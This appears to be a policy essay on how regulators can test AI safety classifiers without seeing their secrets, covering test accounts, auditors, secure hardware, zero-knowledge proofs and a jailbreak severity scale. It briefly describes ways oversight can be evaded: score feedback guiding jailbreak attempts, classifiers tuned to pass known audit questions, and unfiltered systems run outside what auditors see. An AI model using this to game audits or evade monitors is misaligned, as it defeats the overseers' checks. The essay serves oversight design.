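Structured access means letting outsiders use or inspect a system under set limits without handing it over. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* is mainly about who should be able to use powerful models. It gives the example of GPT-3, which researchers studied by sending prompts to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI kept the model and could cut off anyone who broke its rules. Shevlane also suggested that researchers could send in their own analysis code and get back only the results, as some do with private health records.

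The same idea can apply to regulators. Shevlane gives the example of a sniffer dog, which can alert police to explosives in a suitcase without anyone opening it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2016) makes the related point that overseers should first work out what they need to learn about a system, then make sure they can learn it even if the rest stays secret. Together, these suggest that companies should reveal only as much as is needed to answer the regulator's question.

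Limited access works well for security. In the hypothetical example of a safeguard with 100 flaws, giving the government the details was better than only letting it test the safeguard only if the chance of a leak was below about 4%. Limited access also slightly reduces the risk of censorship, because an official who learns that a classifier blocked 291 of 300 weapons requests has no rule text to edit.

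### Supervised tests and reading rooms

The simplest method is a supervised account that the company hosts on its own servers. Officials send prompts and receive the system's answers, perhaps with the classifier's result for each one. This shows how the system handled those prompts on that day, but not what it would do with a prompt nobody tried.

The officials learn more if the account returns the classifier's score instead of only a verdict of "blocked" or "allowed". The score lets them see whether each change to a prompt brought them closer to getting through, while a verdict alone leaves them guessing why an attack failed. A company could therefore show scores only to people looking for jailbreaks and give everyone else verdicts.

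A supervised account also exposes the officials' questions to the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for outside testing protect the company's secrets but let the company see the whole audit. A company that knows the questions can train its classifier to pass the audit. Some questions are also sensitive. For example, a weapons agency's best question may reveal which step of building a weapon the agency thinks is hardest.

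Officials may need to read documents to understand a company's reasons or internal rules. The company can let named officials read them in a room on its premises or on a locked-down screen, have staff answer their questions, and check their notes for secrets before they leave. Officials then learn what the company has written down, but not whether the running system matches it. They can also leave with anything they remember, as they can at the centres where governments read Windows code. This matters little for a long policy document, but more for an effective jailbreak, which may be only one sentence long.

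### Auditors and staged disclosure

A government can rely on an independent auditor instead of seeing the details itself. The regulator sets the question, the auditor examines whatever it needs under a confidentiality agreement, and the regulator receives only the conclusion. In 2026, for example, METR assessed the risks from models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Charnock and colleagues note that all four companies let it examine their strongest ones. One auditor can serve several governments, though it also becomes an attractive target for thieves.

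The conclusion is only as reliable as the auditor who reaches it. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have their own interests, and say regulators should look at who pays them. An auditor whom the company hires and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company.

Cofone and Strandburg also describe phased disclosure, in which a regulator asks for more only when earlier answers look wrong. For a safety classifier, the stages might be:

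1. The company publishes its overall error rates and how it calculated them.
2. If the rates look odd, it has to explain them.
3. If the explanation isn't convincing, the regulator sees a breakdown by subject and some of the test questions.
4. If doubts remain, expert testers get classifier scores and details of the design.

A company with good safeguards may never have to go beyond the first stage. In Cofone and Strandburg's view, a company that says it can't produce any error rates has already failed that stage. But the first stage relies on the company's own figures, so a bad classifier could escape notice if the test was easy. A regulator could deal with this by sending a few companies to the third stage at random, much as tax inspectors audit some people whose returns look fine.

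### Computers that keep both sides' secrets

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It allows a government to test a classifier without seeing it, and without showing the company the questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the checks that make this trustworthy. Applied to a classifier, the process would go roughly like this:

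1. The two sides agree on a test program, which both can read.
2. The chip loads the program and computes a "measurement", a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The government sends the chip a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing the number and the measurement.
4. The government checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches the agreed program, and that the number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report.
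5. The company makes the same checks. It then loads its encrypted classifier, and the government loads its encrypted questions.
6. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of this kind that runs on Amazon's cloud and publishes its results to a public registry. Running a model in the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on the graphics chips AI companies normally use. That would be far too expensive for all of a company's traffic but is affordable for a test of a few thousand questions.

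Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The company also has to read the test program carefully, because the program could be written to output pieces of the classifier disguised as a score. Large AI systems run on many chips at once, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from just one of them may not give an auditor enough information. This is less of a problem for a classifier, which is usually much smaller than the model it protects.

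### Proving a score without showing the model

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. In a cryptographic commitment, the company publishes a short code computed from its classifier, which reveals nothing about the classifier but commits the company to that exact version. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the classifier is true without revealing anything else about it. Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* combines the two techniques so that an organisation can show it applied a decision policy properly while keeping all or part of the policy secret.

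Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to language models. The auditor first chooses a scoring rule *L*, and the company commits to its model's weights, *θ*. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, *S*. The company runs them and proves that

*v* = *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*S*)),

where *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*S*) is what the committed model produces on those questions and *v* is the score. The order is important, because the company can't tune a model to questions it hasn't seen. One of the scoring rules they suggest is a safety check on requests that the model should refuse.

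Such proofs are quick to check but slow to make. Much of a language model's computation is adding up huge numbers of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms to *n* short rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number and the company has to give a consistent reply, so a false claim will almost certainly fail. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. But the company has to process every term and account for every intermediate value the model computed. One system needs nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

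Researchers disagree about how close this technique is to practical use, partly because it is changing fast. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated it as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it surveyed offered it. The paper also estimated that, for the largest models, the technique would cost orders of magnitude more than companies could bear. Xia and colleagues' November review includes a system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip.

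A regulator also doesn't need a proof for every conversation. Liang and colleagues report that a proof takes 41–59 seconds per test for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Proving the results of 1,000 tests would therefore take a single chip about 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and 36 hours for the larger one. These times cover only the main operations, so complete proofs would take longer, but a company could still produce them once a quarter. Computing time is thus a weak reason to reject proofs for occasional tests of a classifier.

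There are better reasons for caution. Liang and colleagues prove the result for a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may not behave exactly like the original. *Sable* (2026) avoids this by proving the exact computation, but its proofs reveal pieces of the model, so a company that kept using it on a secret classifier would eventually reveal the whole classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a 7-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds, but its guarantees are weaker and its proofs include some of the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps between the assumptions behind such certificates and how people would use them.

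Even a perfect proof covers only the sealed material. It can't show that the questions were good or that the company's customers get the same classifier.

### What government testers get now

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI had far more access to Anthropic's classifiers than any of these minimal methods would provide. Besides the classifier scores, design details and list of known weaknesses, Anthropic gave them internal reports on its safeguards and the criteria it uses to judge prohibited requests. The testers could also use the unprotected models to measure how harmful an unblocked answer would be. At critical times the teams were in touch every day.

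This doesn't necessarily break the principle, because the testers were asking how a skilled attacker might get through, which is much harder to answer than whether the classifier blocks a fixed set of requests. Anthropic thinks the deeper access helped them find more complex flaws. But its public account leaves out how long the agencies may keep the documents, who else in government may read them, and whether officials may use them for anything besides testing.

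On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic announced some new commitments to it:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated agencies get early access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
- When Anthropic finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify "appropriate government counterparts" and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.
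- Officials will see its reports on threats before the public does.
- Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

These terms mostly cover what Anthropic will do and set few limits on officials. "Share" could mean opening a test account or sending a copy of the classifier, which carry very different risks. The risks also depend heavily on whether the appropriate counterparts defend computers or break into them. Anthropic does say it wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

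### A scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments can discuss some risks without exchanging details of the safeguards. Anthropic has published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale it is developing with other companies. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools can already do the same thing | it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
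| Breadth | it works on only one software flaw | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | it took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | it is already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which people can raise but not lower, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix.

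Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that an Alibaba engineer found in 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it that December, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be rated CJS-0.

With such a scale, a company could tell a minister that it had found a level 3 jailbreak and expected to fix it by a given date, without sharing the prompt. The scale might also have helped in June. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, it provided no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. Officials could have checked this by giving the same task to other models, without access to Fable 5's safeguards.

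Adding the scores is rather crude. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, although the first could allow a disastrous attack and the second probably couldn't. People can raise the first jailbreak's severity level, but that relies on the kind of judgement the scale is meant to make more consistent. Because a secret jailbreak scores lower than a public one, a leak from a government office could also raise the severity of a jailbreak that a company had reported to it.

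### Three questions about one classifier

Suppose a regulator approved a company's classifier in March. In September, the regulator wants to know whether the classifier still blocks weapons requests, whether it also blocks political speech, and whether the company has changed it. The regulator could demand the classifier's rule text and threshold, along with the company's test questions. The table lists what it could ask for instead.

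| Question | Least revealing evidence | What officials learn | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it block weapons requests? | A test on 300 new requests inside secure hardware | The share it blocked | The rules, threshold and weights |
| Does it also block political speech? | An independent group's published test, using ordinary accounts | The same refusal rates as everyone else | The rules on political topics, or a say in the questions |
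| Has it changed since March? | A commitment from March, compared with a signed report from the machines now running it | Yes or no | What the company changed |

If the classifier blocks all 300 requests in the weapons test, that is good evidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests, because a classifier that missed 1% would block all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds only for requests like those in the test. To find out whether a clever attacker can get through, the regulator would need expert testers with more access.

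For political speech, the testers could send matched requests, such as a satirical poem about each party's leader, and compare the refusals. The Oversight Board's study shows that outsiders can do this without a company's help. A refusal affects users the same way whether a classifier or the model's training causes it, so the regulator doesn't need to inspect either. If requests about one party are refused more often, the regulator can ask the company to explain the difference publicly.

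The commitment should cover the threshold and system prompt as well as the classifier. It also needs a long random number mixed in, because otherwise an official could work out a short secret, such as a threshold of 0.5, by trying likely values until one matched the code.

A change in a model's configuration code doesn't mean that anything is wrong. Ristea and Mavroudis found between 37 and 223 different codes under each OpenAI model name in two months, and some of those changes may have been trivial. If every change needed new approval, companies would fix jailbreaks more slowly, so a change could instead trigger another 300-question test.

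### What testers aren't shown

All of these methods work only if the company presents the right system. Secure hardware shows what ran inside it, but the company could be running an unfiltered version elsewhere. X filed three risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, and cryptography would not have corrected that omission. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily confirm a company's report without access to its models and the systems around them. A regulator therefore also needs a complete list of the company's systems, with penalties for leaving one out.

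Limited access can hide problems, because it works only if the regulator asks the right question. A regulator that asks for the share of weapons requests blocked won't learn whether anyone reads the monitoring logs. Reading the full internal report, including examples that a narrower request might have missed, led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. A few experts should probably have the right to examine a company's safeguards without a specific question, even though this exposes more information than a test would.

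### Why limited access doesn't stop a censor

Limited access protects free speech much less than it protects security, because a censor mainly needs to know how the system responds. Chinese officials already question chatbots through test accounts before launch. Liang and colleagues' method would work equally well for them. The auditor chooses the questions and the scoring rule, so a company could prove, without revealing any of the model's weights, that its chatbot refuses 95% of questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, just as it could for questions about nerve agents.

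Limited access also does not remove officials' leverage. A company waiting for permission to sell its product, as Anthropic was in June, has good reason to accept their demands even if they have learned little about its classifier.

Secure hardware can even make censorship harder to detect. It hides the government's questions from the company, which stops the company from cheating but also prevents it from checking whether the questions concern pathogens or dissidents. One remedy would be for a body independent of the government to inspect a random sample of the questions.

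### When another government asks

A company that lets American and British officials test its safeguards will have to explain why it refuses others. Shevlane also considered this problem, since a developer that controls access can turn away a repressive government. But a company that does so may lose a market or put its local staff at risk, and the refusal looks arbitrary unless the company can give a reason that it applies to every government.

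A company could publish conditions that any government has to meet. For example, the testing agency must report flaws to the company, no law may require the agency to pass them to intelligence services, and the company must be able to challenge demands in an independent court. These conditions would exclude China, but friendlier governments could also find them hard to meet. The NSA used the EternalBlue flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft, and Britain tried to keep its order to Apple secret. A company that applied its conditions honestly might have to refuse some American and British agencies while working with others.

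Sharing test results is easier than sharing access to the classifier. If one trusted body tests the classifier and publishes a signed score, ten governments can read the score without any of them receiving secret details. At the illustrative risk used earlier, giving those details to ten governments would create about a 45% chance of a leak within three years. Governments may still insist on asking their own questions, particularly about local languages or laws. The company could run those questions through secure hardware for governments that meet its conditions and offer the others only the published score.

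Offering limited access doesn't help much if the law requires full disclosure. The company can then challenge the demand, comply or leave the country, and leaving is hard if it has many customers there.

### Rules for the officials

Technical limits can't stop officials from misusing their access, so the law has to. It could start by allowing tests only for a few named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and banning officials from using what they learn for anything else. The ban would need to be enforceable. For example, a court could cancel any order that relied on material from a test outside the list.

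Testers should also work in a different agency from the officials who buy AI, restrict its sale or spy on other countries. The United States doesn't have this separation, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. Testers would still need to report serious dangers, but they could share a severity level and their reasons while keeping the jailbreak within the team that found it.

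Access logs should record who ran each test or opened each document, and when, so that misuse is easier to prove. Since anyone who controls a log can rewrite it, the agency could publish a daily cryptographic commitment to the log's contents, which would expose later changes. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes something similar for secret surveillance orders in the United States. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove that those actions were consistent, and calculate totals without revealing individual cases. The same approach could show the public how often officials had asked companies to change what their models refuse.

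Publishing only the total number of government demands isn't enough when those demands affect speech. If an official asks a company to make its chatbot refuse something new, the official and the company should both promptly publish the request, along with the official's name and legal authority. They could delay publishing reports of jailbreaks until the company has a fix. An official could still phone the company and leave no record, but the law could at least make unrecorded requests non-binding and allow the company to publish them.

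Finally, companies need a court that can act quickly. Cofone and Strandburg note that judges can already examine secret evidence in private or limit it to the lawyers and experts in a case. Secrecy is therefore not a good reason to avoid review. Getting a fast ruling is harder. Anthropic waited almost six months for Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's ban, whereas Fable 5 was offline for only nineteen days, and few companies would start a lawsuit that might last longer than the problem. An emergency order could expire after a week unless a judge extended it. Users should also be able to appeal, because a company that wants its product back online may accept a stricter rule on speech without challenging it. Users can appeal only if they know about the government's demand, which is another reason to publish it.
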